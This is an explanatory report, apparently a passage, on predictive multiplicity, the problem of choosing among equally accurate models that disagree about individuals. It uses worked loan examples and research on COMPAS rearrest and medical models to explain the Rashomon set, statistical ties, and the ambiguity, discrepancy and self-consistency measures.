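# Choosing among equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases

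## How a prediction model is fitted, tested and chosen

A prediction model is a rule for using known facts about a person to guess something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a released prisoner will offend again, or whether a patient has a disease. A computer usually derives the rule from past records. The deployer is the organisation that decides which model to use on real people. It often has several to choose from, because the same records can support many models that are right equally often but give different answers about the same person. Statisticians have known this for decades, but most of the research is recent. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, searched the computer science literature and found 80 papers mainly about the subject.

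### Fitting a model to past loans

Suppose a small lender has records of several thousand past loans. The records give each borrower's income, debts and number of late payments at the time of application. These are the features, the facts a model may use. The records also show whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. This is the label, the outcome the model has to predict. The lender has labels only for people it lent to, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

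Training, or fitting, is a search among models of a given kind for the one whose predictions come closest to the labels, as measured by a number called the loss. One common loss squares the difference between the predicted chance of default and the outcome, coded as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. If a model predicts a 90% chance of default for a borrower who repaid, the loss on that borrower is 0.81. If it had predicted 60%, the loss would have been 0.36. Training makes the total loss over all borrowers as small as it can.

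This report refers repeatedly to four kinds of model. A linear scoring table gives points for features and adds them up. The lender's table might give two points for an income below $30,000, one for debts above $10,000 and one for every late payment, with more points meaning more risk. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The lender's tree predicts default for anyone with two or more late payments. For everyone else, it predicts default if debts exceed $20,000 and repayment otherwise.

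Gradient-boosted trees are many small trees added together, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, they made up 32% of reported uses of AI, far more than any other type. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and can have anything from a few dozen weights to many billions. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes its training as a repeated cycle in which the system makes predictions for a batch of examples, compares each with its label and adds up the losses. The system then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the total.

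The lender's scoring table and decision tree are interpretable models because a person can read them and follow the whole calculation. A model is a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow, as several hundred boosted trees or a large neural network would be. Even a simple model is a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

### Testing it on people it has not seen

A tree with enough questions could give every past borrower their own branch. It would make no mistakes on the lender's existing records but might be useless for the next applicant. The lender therefore fits the model on one part of its records, the training data, and holds back the rest as test data. The error rate is the share of predictions on the test data that are wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine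 Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" of machine learning. Modellers may do as they like with the training set, and they rank the resulting models by their performance on the test set.

A real test set would hold hundreds or thousands of borrowers, but ten are enough to show the arithmetic. The lender refuses anyone who scores three or more points on the scoring table and anyone the tree predicts will default.

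| Borrower | Income ($000) | Debts ($000) | Late payments | Points | Scoring table | Decision tree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 48 | 3 | 0 | 0 | lend | lend | repaid |
| Ben | 22 | 15 | 3 | 6 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| Cleo | 24 | 12 | 0 | 3 | **refuse** | lend | repaid |
| Dan | 70 | 12 | 0 | 1 | lend | lend | repaid |
| Eva | 52 | 5 | 2 | 2 | **lend** | refuse | defaulted |
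| Finn | 28 | 2 | 0 | 2 | lend | lend | repaid |
| Gus | 61 | 24 | 0 | 1 | lend | **refuse** | repaid |
| Hana | 35 | 26 | 2 | 3 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| Ivo | 27 | 4 | 1 | 3 | refuse | **lend** | defaulted |
| June | 41 | 8 | 1 | 1 | lend | lend | repaid |

*Invented data; bold marks a mistake.*

The three-point cut-off is a threshold, which turns a score into a decision. The lender can move it without refitting the model. Because the model is meant to detect default, a false positive is someone like Cleo, whom the lender would have refused although she repaid. A false negative is someone like Eva, whom it would have accepted although she defaulted. If the lender lowers the threshold to two points, it refuses Eva but also Finn, who repaid. The scoring table still makes two mistakes in ten, but both are now false positives.

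Whether that is an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from the widely used software library scikit-learn, uses German credit records in which lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. With those costs, the lender's original threshold costs six units (one false negative, one false positive) and the lower one costs two. More generally, if an applicant's chance of default is *p*, the expected cost is 5*p* for lending and 1 − *p* for refusing, so refusing is cheaper whenever *p* is above one sixth. The software's default threshold is one half. On the German records, tuning the threshold to these costs improved the financial result by a factor of almost two.

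The error rate can also mislead when the outcome is rare. *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a model that always predicts no fatal traffic accident. It is right about nearly everyone but has no value for assessing risk. If only 3% of the lender's borrowers defaulted, predicting that all of them would repay would be 97% accurate.

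### Equal error, different people

At the three-point threshold, the scoring table and the tree each make one false positive and one false negative among the ten people, so they are equal on every measure so far. But the table is wrong about Cleo and Eva, and the tree is wrong about Gus and Ivo, so the two models disagree about four people. With the tree, Cleo, who earns little and has never paid late, gets a loan, and Gus, who earns well and owes a lot, does not. The scoring table reverses both decisions.

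With yes-or-no predictions, two models disagree about a person exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *b* is the share of people about whom both are wrong, then

disagreement = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

For the lender, the disagreement is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.4. If both models had been wrong about the same two people, it would have been zero. The error rates alone don't determine *b*, so they only loosely limit the disagreement. In the conference tutorial *The Many Faces of Multiplicity in ML*, Ganesh and Watson-Daniels do the same calculation for error rates of 9% and 10% and find that the two models may disagree about anywhere from 1% to 19% of people.

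Such conflicts between equally accurate models are called predictive multiplicity. They can occur even when the models are interpretable. Anyone can read both of the lender's models in full and see why Cleo gets a different result from each, but the test results still give no reason to prefer either model.

Similarly accurate models can disagree on individual cases even when they are the same kind of model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two college admissions models produced by the same procedure, one fitted to a single year of applications and the other to that year and the year before. Their overall performance was similar, yet they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The share of decisions that depend on the choice of model is much smaller, since many applicants can move up or down a tenth without crossing any cut-off.

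Fitting a model involves chance even when the data are fixed. A neural network starts from random weights, and many boosting programs show each tree a random part of the records. The computer generates this randomness from a random seed, a starting number that the developer types in. Repeating the fit with the same seed and set-up reproduces the model, but changing the seed may change it. Ganesh and colleagues class the seed as an arbitrary choice, one whose effect on the model nobody can tell before training. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that relying on any single model in medicine exposes some patients to predictions "ultimately determined by a random seed".

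Testing often fails to identify a single best model. In *4Cast Lab*, Gogas (2026) fitted ten model configurations to simulated records of 250 loan applicants, using 199 for training and 51 for testing. He chose among them by cross-validation, which means repeatedly testing each one on parts of the training data held back from fitting. On the test data, the chosen model did significantly better than a forecast from the overall default rate, but it was statistically tied with all nine alternatives. It classified 48 of the 51 applicants correctly, while two models that had done worse in cross-validation classified 50 correctly. With so few test applicants, this result does not show that the ten models are equally good, only that the test could not tell them apart.

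### Breiman's Rashomon effect

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed that a class of models often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. He gave this phenomenon its usual name, the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened.

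His simplest case is a linear equation that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration. The first and third share only one variable, the eighth (x8), and the second shares none with either, so a reader would get three almost unrelated answers about which variables matter. In his own experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, all about equally good on the test set.

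Breiman criticized his fellow statisticians' habit of fitting an equation to data, checking the fit, and then treating the equation as a description of how nature had produced the data. Two statisticians could fit different equations to the same data, and both equations could pass the standard checks while describing different processes. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model describes the real process.

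Loan models with nearly equal accuracy can also rely on different features. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted several kinds of model to records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Boosted trees reached an accuracy of 72% and logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, reached 73%. To see what each model relied on, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling an external risk rating raised the loss by 18% for the boosted trees and 2% for the logistic regression. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised it by 3% for the boosted trees and 23% for the logistic regression. An applicant who asked which feature had counted most would therefore get a different answer depending on which model the lender used.

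A lender who cares only about predictions might not mind this, because two models can rely on different features and still reach the same decision about everyone. Breiman's argument is about explanations and does not rule that out. People the models disagree about, such as Cleo, Eva, Gus and Ivo, present a separate problem, and their number has to be measured case by case.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a tolerance of the best one. As a formula:

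R(ε) = { *f* ∈ F : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(*f*) is the error or loss of model *f*, *f*\* is the best model in the class, and ε is the tolerance, the largest gap in error at which two models are treated as equally accurate. Models in the same Rashomon set are called competing models. The Rashomon set is also called the "set of good models" or the "ε-level set".

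In this example, F contains only five of the lender's options: the scoring table with a threshold of two, three or four points, the tree, and the policy of lending to everyone. The lowest error rate among them is 0.2. With ε = 0, the Rashomon set contains three models: the tree and the tables with thresholds of two and three points. Raising ε to 0.1 adds the table with a threshold of four points, which refuses only Ben and misses three defaulters. Raising ε to 0.2 adds the policy of lending to everyone, which makes four mistakes in ten.

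Published definitions differ in ways that matter in practice. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) compares each model with a reference model, which need not be the best one and may be a rule already in use, such as an emergency-room flowchart. It also separates the set defined by expected loss over the whole population from the set defined by loss on a sample. A lender can compute only the second and has to hope that it resembles the first. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) allows the tolerance to be a fixed amount or a percentage of the reference model's loss. Ganesh and colleagues object that a single measure of loss is too narrow, and ask that competing models be close on every performance measure used in the selection. The lender's scoring table supports their objection. It has the same error rate at two points and at three, but with errors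 weighted five to one the costs are two and six, so a lender that counts costs would not call the two versions equal.

A deployer with a Rashomon set has to choose among models that are about equally accurate. It also has to know whether a model that people can understand would be less accurate. Breiman thought that it generally would. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, gave forests of many trees an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, and called this conflict the Occam dilemma. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses Breiman's own discovery, the Rashomon effect, to argue against him on the grounds that if a problem has many different good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

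## When two models count as equally accurate, and why ties arise

The lender's scoring table and decision tree each made two mistakes on ten borrowers, but a sample that small gives almost no evidence of how they would perform on thousands more. Two models tie exactly if they would have the same error rate across all future applicants. They tie within sampling error if the gap between them on the test data is small enough that it could be due to chance. A deployer can also declare a tie by setting a tolerance, which is the largest difference in error rates it will ignore.

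### What a test can settle

Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 borrowers and they disagree about 100. About the other 900, both models are right or both are wrong, so only the 100 affect the gap. Give each borrower a score of +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy. The squared scores are 1 for 100 borrowers and 0 for the rest, so the variance is about 0.1 and

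standard error = √(0.1 / 1,000) = 0.01,

or one percentage point. The standard error is the typical distance between the gap in a sample and the true gap. By convention, statisticians rule out chance only when a gap exceeds about two standard errors. A result of 81.4% against 80% therefore settles nothing. To come out ahead, a model would have to be right about at least 60 of the 100 disputed borrowers.

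Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation for comparing language models because two models usually do badly on the same questions. If the lender treated the two accuracies as independent, it would need a gap of about 3.5 points. McNemar's test (1947), which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends for comparing two classifiers, also uses only the disputed cases. A small test can fail to detect even a large gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves about half of 164 programming problems. Another model must beat it by 11 points without pairing, and typically by 8 with pairing, for the test to detect the difference.

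Whether models tie can depend on how ties are calculated. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* studies sets of 50 medical imaging networks that differed only in some of their random starting weights. Under its main method, two networks tie if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlap. On 156 breast ultrasound test images, the best network of one type had an error rate of 9.6%, and another would have needed an error rate of 21.8% to count as worse. On 3,421 blood cell test images, the figures were 0.7% and 1.4%.

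Among 50 networks of one type that read abdominal CT scans, only two had intervals that did not overlap the best network's. McNemar's test, applied to the same networks' test predictions, left only six of the other 49 tied with the best. Checking for overlapping intervals is cautious and misses real differences. Comparing every network with the best of 50 can show differences that aren't real, because the top score on any one test is partly luck.

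Failing to find a difference in accuracy does not show that there is none, as *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) points out. If the lender's 100 disputed cases split 52 to 48, the accuracy gap is 0.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.4. The lender can show that the models are within one point of each other only if the whole interval lies within one point of zero. At the same rate of disagreement, that takes more than 3,800 borrowers, even if the two models score the same.

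### Setting the tolerance

Researchers often set the tolerance by convention. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial, treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses the same limit but acknowledges that analysts set it from experience and that no limit is uniquely correct. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes every model whose error is within 15% of the best model's, because 15% was a "stabilized midpoint" of the values tried. Choosing a tolerance this way may produce a set of convenient size, but it gives someone deploying a model no reason to be indifferent among the models in the set.

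It is better to base the tolerance on the consequences of the extra mistakes. If the lender decides 10,000 applications a year, one point of accuracy is 100 mistakes. It might accept that many in exchange for a model its customers can understand, or it might accept only ten, a tolerance of a tenth of a point. Test data cannot determine the right tolerance, but the number of test cases limits which tolerances the lender can check. If two models disagree about 10% of people, confirming a tie to within a tenth of a point would take about 384,000 test cases. The lender should also fix the tolerance before it sees which models qualify, so that it cannot widen it to include a model it prefers.

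The number of qualifying models grows very quickly as the tolerance rises, so most of them fall only just within it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for large data sets and small tolerances, the average model in the Rashomon set loses almost as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. A lender that picked at random from a set with a one-point tolerance should therefore expect to lose nearly a point of accuracy, rather than half a point.

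*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) sets the tolerance at 5% of the best score rather than a fixed amount, because the lowest achievable error differs between its data sets. For the lender, 5% would mean one percentage point if the best model had an error of 20%, and a tenth of a percentage point if it had an error of 2%. A percentage makes sense for comparing different tasks, but *Data as a Lever* (2025) argues that within one task, the standard for a good model should not change when someone processes the data differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a biology study with no correct labels, instead bases its standard on the variation that comes from changing the random seed.

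The lender can apply its tolerance only to a sample, so Fisher and colleagues calculate how much to widen the tolerance so that a model that truly belongs to the set is unlikely to be left out. If *n* is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance of missing the model, the tolerance for yes-or-no errors widens by 2√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). With 1,000 cases and a 5% chance, that is 7.7 percentage points. Because the guarantee holds for any pattern of errors, it is much looser than the paired calculation. For a family of linear regressions, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, derive confidence sets for the Rashomon set to account for uncertainty about which models belong to it.

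### Ties on one measure or for one group

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct at one threshold, but a lender may also want to rank applicants by risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, describes three models of the FICO credit data as comparable, with AUCs of 0.757, 0.792 and 0.801. A lender that works down a ranked list might not consider them tied, because the weakest model puts about 24 in 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer in the wrong order, and the strongest about 20.

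Models can also tie on accuracy and differ in calibration. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 10% chance of default, 10% do default. Suppose one model correctly gives a group of borrowers a 10% chance and another gives them 40%. With a threshold of one half, a lender using either model would approve the whole group. But if a default costs five times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the threshold should be one sixth, and a lender using the second model would reject the whole group. Ganesh and colleagues give each measure its own tolerance because of such cases.

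Two models can be equally accurate overall but differ widely in accuracy on a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test borrowers are under 25. One model makes 180 mistakes on the older borrowers and 20 on the young ones, and the other makes 170 and 30. Both are 80% accurate overall, but their error rates on young borrowers are 20% and 30%. If the models disagree on 20 of the 100 young borrowers, the standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points, so a ten-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance. A deployer that cares about such a group needs to test enough of its members to detect such a gap.

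### Where ties come from

Parikh divides the causes of ties into statistical, structural and procedural. Statistical ties arise because records are finite and noisy. Borrowers with identical features may have different outcomes, and a better model may not show its advantage in a small sample. More data helps because the standard bounds on the gap between a model's error in a sample and in the population shrink with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many records halve them.

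Infinite data would eliminate ties within sampling error, as Parikh describes, but not necessarily ties declared by setting a tolerance. If the tolerance is one point, we would know exactly which models are within a point of the best, but there might still be thousands of them.

Structural ties can come from facts that the data never contain, such as whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the lender has always refused people with four or more late payments. Two models that make opposite predictions about these people but agree about everyone else will fit its records equally well, and another 100,000 loans under the same policy would not change that. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for a simple case in which all the training data come from one group and a hidden coin flip determines the outcomes in another. More data from the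 first group never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, the lender could learn something about the people it normally refuses by lending to a few of them.

Parikh's other structural cause is a non-convex objective. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest possible loss. A neural network's loss has many valleys, often of similar depth, and more data of the same kind need not reduce them to one. Some of these valleys hold models that make identical predictions. For example, ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in 3.6 million orders without changing any prediction, as long as their connections move with them. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how many people are affected by the choice among them.

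Procedural ties come from the way people fit models. The search for a good model may stop early or end at a different model for each random seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 neural networks, varying one source of chance at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights produced the widest spread in accuracy, so fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best, but those networks often disagreed more than the larger sets from the other two sources.

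Restricting the kind of model can also create a tie. Suppose half of applicants rent their homes and, independently, half have recently changed jobs. The default rate is zero if neither applies, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If the lender allows only one feature, a model based on housing gives renters a 30% risk and owners 10%. A model based on jobs gives 30% to people who have recently changed jobs and 10% to everyone else. Both models are calibrated and exactly equally accurate at every threshold, but half of all applicants get 10% from one and 30% from the other. More records would only confirm the tie, while a model with both features would break it and give those applicants 20%.

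Restricting the kinds of model considered can also hide ties by leaving out good models of other kinds. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, search several classes of model together because nobody knows beforehand which class will do best. Parikh's categories also overlap. A network's random seed matters partly because its loss has several minima, so the resulting ties are both structural and procedural. The categories are useful to a deployer for choosing a remedy, which may be more records, different records or another way of fitting the model.

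### Multiplicity, variance and uncertainty

Statisticians already have a name, variance, for how much a prediction changes when the same procedure is fitted to different samples. Ganesh and colleagues compare it with one measure of predictive multiplicity. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for a person with features *x*, then

variance = Var over data sets *D* of *f*(*x*)

multiplicity = Var over models in the Rashomon set *R* of *f*(*x*).

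Multiplicity involves different models of the same data, unlike variance, which comes from applying the same procedure to different data. A lender with one set of records and several good models faces multiplicity.

Uncertainty about a person's outcome differs from multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome ranges from zero bits for certainty to one bit for an even chance. They calculate it after averaging the predictions of all possible models, weighted by how plausible each model is given the data. For multiplicity, they average only over the Rashomon set, which excludes models too inaccurate to be deployed.

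The entropy version of multiplicity, adopted only for this comparison, can't distinguish disagreement between models from uncertainty they all share. Suppose every competing model gives one applicant a 50% chance of default, while half of them give another applicant 10% and the other half 90%. Both averages are 50%, so both applicants score one bit. The variance across models is zero for the first applicant and 0.16 for the second, and only the second applicant's prediction depends on which model the lender picks.

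A sceptic might object that multiplicity is just another name for uncertainty, and the two do overlap. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), on medical models, separates the randomness of a patient's outcome from uncertainty about a model's estimates, its specification and its fitness for a new setting. Uncertainty about estimates and specification covers much of what computer scientists call multiplicity. Models also tend to disagree about the people whose predictions are uncertain. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports almost no disagreement among competing models where their average confidence was above 90%, and disagreement rates of 50–80% near the decision threshold. Ganesh and colleagues accept that looking at more models adds little when the problem is noise in the outcome.

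*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that even calibrated models may conflict, as the housing and job models do. A renter who has kept her job gets 30% from one and 10% from the other, and each figure is the correct average for some group she belongs to. A lender who saw only one figure would not know about the conflict. The lender's choice of model can decide whether she gets the loan, even though it does not make her future any less random.

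Young found that when developers retrain a neural network several times, how much the copies disagree depends on the training procedure. Under some conditions, the disagreement falls to zero even though real uncertainty remains. Under others, it depends on the size of the random starting weights, and doubling that size quadruples the variance between copies. Agreement among retrained networks is therefore weak evidence that the records are enough to settle a person's case, because the networks may all have filled a gap in the data in the same way.

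## Counting the people whose prediction depends on the choice of model

A deployer with several equally accurate models still needs to know how many people the choice among them affects. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) introduced two measures of this, ambiguity and discrepancy, which later studies build on. Both measures start from a baseline, the model the deployer would normally use.

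Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the deployer swapped the baseline for one competing model. If there are *n* people, *f*₀ is the baseline and R(ε) is the Rashomon set, then

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ max over *f* in R(ε) of 1{*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*₀(*x*ᵢ)} ]

discrepancy = max over *f* in R(ε) of [ (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1{*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*₀(*x*ᵢ)} ]

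The term 1{…} is one if the two predictions for person *i* differ and zero if they match. Ambiguity can count changes made by different models for different people, but discrepancy counts only those made by a single model, so it can never be larger than ambiguity.

Suppose the lender uses the scoring table with a three-point threshold as its baseline and sets a tolerance of zero. Switching to the decision tree would change the decisions on Cleo, Eva, Gus and Ivo. Lowering the threshold to two points would change the decisions on Eva and Finn. Discrepancy is therefore 40% and ambiguity 50%. A tolerance of 0.2 also admits the four-point threshold and the policy of lending to everyone. Ambiguity then rises to 70%, but discrepancy stays at 40%.

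Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features, in which the outcome is "yes" for people with exactly one of the features.

| First feature | Second feature | People | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 25 | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| no | yes | 25 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| yes | no | 25 | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
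| yes | yes | 25 | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

*Bold marks a mistake.*

All four models are linear classifiers, like the lender's scoring table. If the four groups are the corners of a square, the two "yes" groups are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The best a linear classifier can do is get one group wrong, an error rate of 25%. Any two of the models are wrong about different groups, so they disagree about 50 people and discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because for each group one model is wrong and the other three are right. A decision tree that split on both features would make no mistakes.

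### How accuracy limits discrepancy

Two models disagree most when they have no mistakes in common, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline's error rate is *e*, a competing model's is at most *e* + ε, so

discrepancy ≤ 2*e* + ε.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy is at most 11% for a baseline with a 5% error rate and at most 61% for one with a 30% error rate. Marx and colleagues therefore recommend measuring disagreement against the most accurate baseline available, since a less accurate one allows more disagreement.

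Accuracy does not limit ambiguity in this way. Suppose the baseline is wrong about only 1% of people. 99 competing models could all be right about those people and each be wrong about a different 1%. Switching to any one of them would change 2% of predictions, but ambiguity would be 100%.

### Searching for the models that conflict most

The lender can compare five models one by one, but there are infinitely many linear classifiers. Marx and colleagues searched them with integer programming, which solves optimisation problems where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To calculate discrepancy, they gave each person a variable that is one if the new classifier agrees with the baseline and zero otherwise. A solver then looked for the classifier with the smallest total among those whose error rate stayed within the tolerance.

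The solver repeatedly splits the possible solutions into smaller groups. It works out the best result each group could contain and drops any group that cannot beat the best solution found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no competing model conflicts with the baseline more than the one it found. If it runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower limits on the discrepancy.

Computing ambiguity takes one search per person. The solver finds the most accurate classifier that gives this person the opposite prediction from the baseline. If that classifier's error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than the tolerance, the person counts towards ambiguity. Suppose the baseline has an error rate of 32.7% and the best classifier that reverses one defendant's prediction has an error rate of 33.2%. She counts at a tolerance of one percentage point but not at a tenth of a point. Because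 the search doesn't depend on the tolerance, one round of searches gives the ambiguity at every tolerance.

Marx and colleagues used the same technique to find a baseline with the lowest possible error on the training data, so that a badly fitted baseline could not cause the conflicts.

### Predicting rearrest from the COMPAS records

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the tool, along with records of thousands of people it had scored in Broward County, Florida. Researchers have since fitted many models to these records. The recorded outcome is rearrest, an imperfect stand-in for reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest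 rates often differ between demographic groups.

Marx and colleagues used 5,380 cases with 18 features, including age, sex and the number of prior offences. They balanced the data so that half the cases ended in rearrest, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Their baseline model had an error rate of 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on the test data. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity on the training data was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The accuracy limit would have allowed a discrepancy of up to 66.4%.

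The most conflicting model also changed 15.1% of predictions on the test data, so the disagreement extended beyond the cases used for fitting. Another model matched the baseline's training and test error to a tenth of a point but reversed the prediction for a particular defendant. It gave a weight of 10.3 to being 25 or younger, compared with 0.5 in the baseline.

Marx and colleagues looked for the competing model with the smallest racial gap in accuracy. This second criterion did not settle the choice, because 102 competing models had gaps within one point of the smallest.

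The study covered eight data sets, two from COMPAS and six from the US Justice Department's records of felony defendants and released prisoners. Ambiguity at the one-point tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%, even among similar tasks with similar error rates. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

### Cheaper estimates

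Few deployers would run a separate search for every person, so Marx and colleagues also tested the COMPAS rearrest data with a method that takes less computation. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions, varying only the penalties that keep the weights small, and counted the conflicts among the models within the tolerance. This gave an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%, and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%. Any conflict found in a small pool of models is real, but the pool can miss others.

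A better way of building the pool can make estimates that take little computation much more accurate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* varied both the settings and the training data, giving each model a random resample of the records. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees produced this way gave an ambiguity of 48%. An algorithm that lists every sufficiently accurate tree of limited size found more than two million, with an ambiguity of 52%.

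Resampling made a large difference in an experiment on artificial data. The researchers made the outcome random for half of the cases, so they knew that good models should split evenly on those cases and agree on the rest. Fitting 10,000 trees to the same records greatly understated the disagreement, while fitting just 200 trees to resampled records came close to the right answer. These results are for decision trees, so we can't use them to estimate how much resampling would have narrowed the gap in Marx and colleagues' estimate for linear models.

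The same researchers propose a measure for individuals, the conflict ratio, which is the share of competing models whose prediction for a person differs from the majority's. It runs from zero, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Ambiguity counts everyone whose conflict ratio is above zero. A higher cut-off, such as 0.4, counts only people for whom the models split almost evenly.

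### Conflicting risk scores

Many deployers use the estimated risk itself, and counts of yes-or-no conflicts can miss large differences in it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example of two models with nearly the same loss and AUC. One estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Their yes-or-no predictions for that person match at a threshold of one half but conflict at one sixth.

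Watson-Daniels and colleagues give each person a viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model assigns to that person. They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to risk scores by counting a conflict only if the estimate changes by at least a chosen amount, δ. To find these conflicts, they refit the model while forcing one person's risk up or down to a set level, and check whether the loss stays within the tolerance. The table shows their results for a tolerance of 1% in the loss and a δ of 20 percentage points.

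| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnoea data have the highest ambiguity and the lowest discrepancy. For nearly every patient, some good model would change the estimated risk by 20 points or more, but no single good model would do so for more than 1.2% of patients. A hospital might conclude from discrepancy alone that the choice of model hardly matters, or from ambiguity alone that the risk scores are worthless.

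The choice of model matters much more for some people's predictions than for others'. In experiments with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that models conflicted most on unusual cases near the boundary between the two predictions, and less on unusual cases far from it. Models also conflicted more on members of a small group whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's. In the real data, fewer than 10% of cases with more than 20 exact duplicates had conflicting scores, probably because changing the estimate for one such case also changes it for all its duplicates.

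### Self-consistency

Ambiguity counts a person in the same way whether one model in a thousand would change her prediction or half of them would. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random from a set agree about a given person. If *k* of *B* models predict default and the rest predict repayment, then *k*(*B* − *k*) pairs disagree, out of *B*(*B* − 1)/2 pairs in total, so

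self-consistency = 1 − 2*k*(*B* − *k*) / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

With 100 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, 0.98 if one predicts differently from the rest, 0.82 if ten do, and about 0.49 if they split evenly. As the number of models grows, the minimum approaches 0.5, the same value as for predictions made by tossing a coin.

Cooper and colleagues fitted 101 random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on each prediction, to resampled COMPAS records. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was about 0.5. But these forests are not competing models in the strict sense, because they came from one training procedure and the researchers did not drop the less accurate ones. Some of the disagreement may therefore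 come from forests that a deployer would have rejected.

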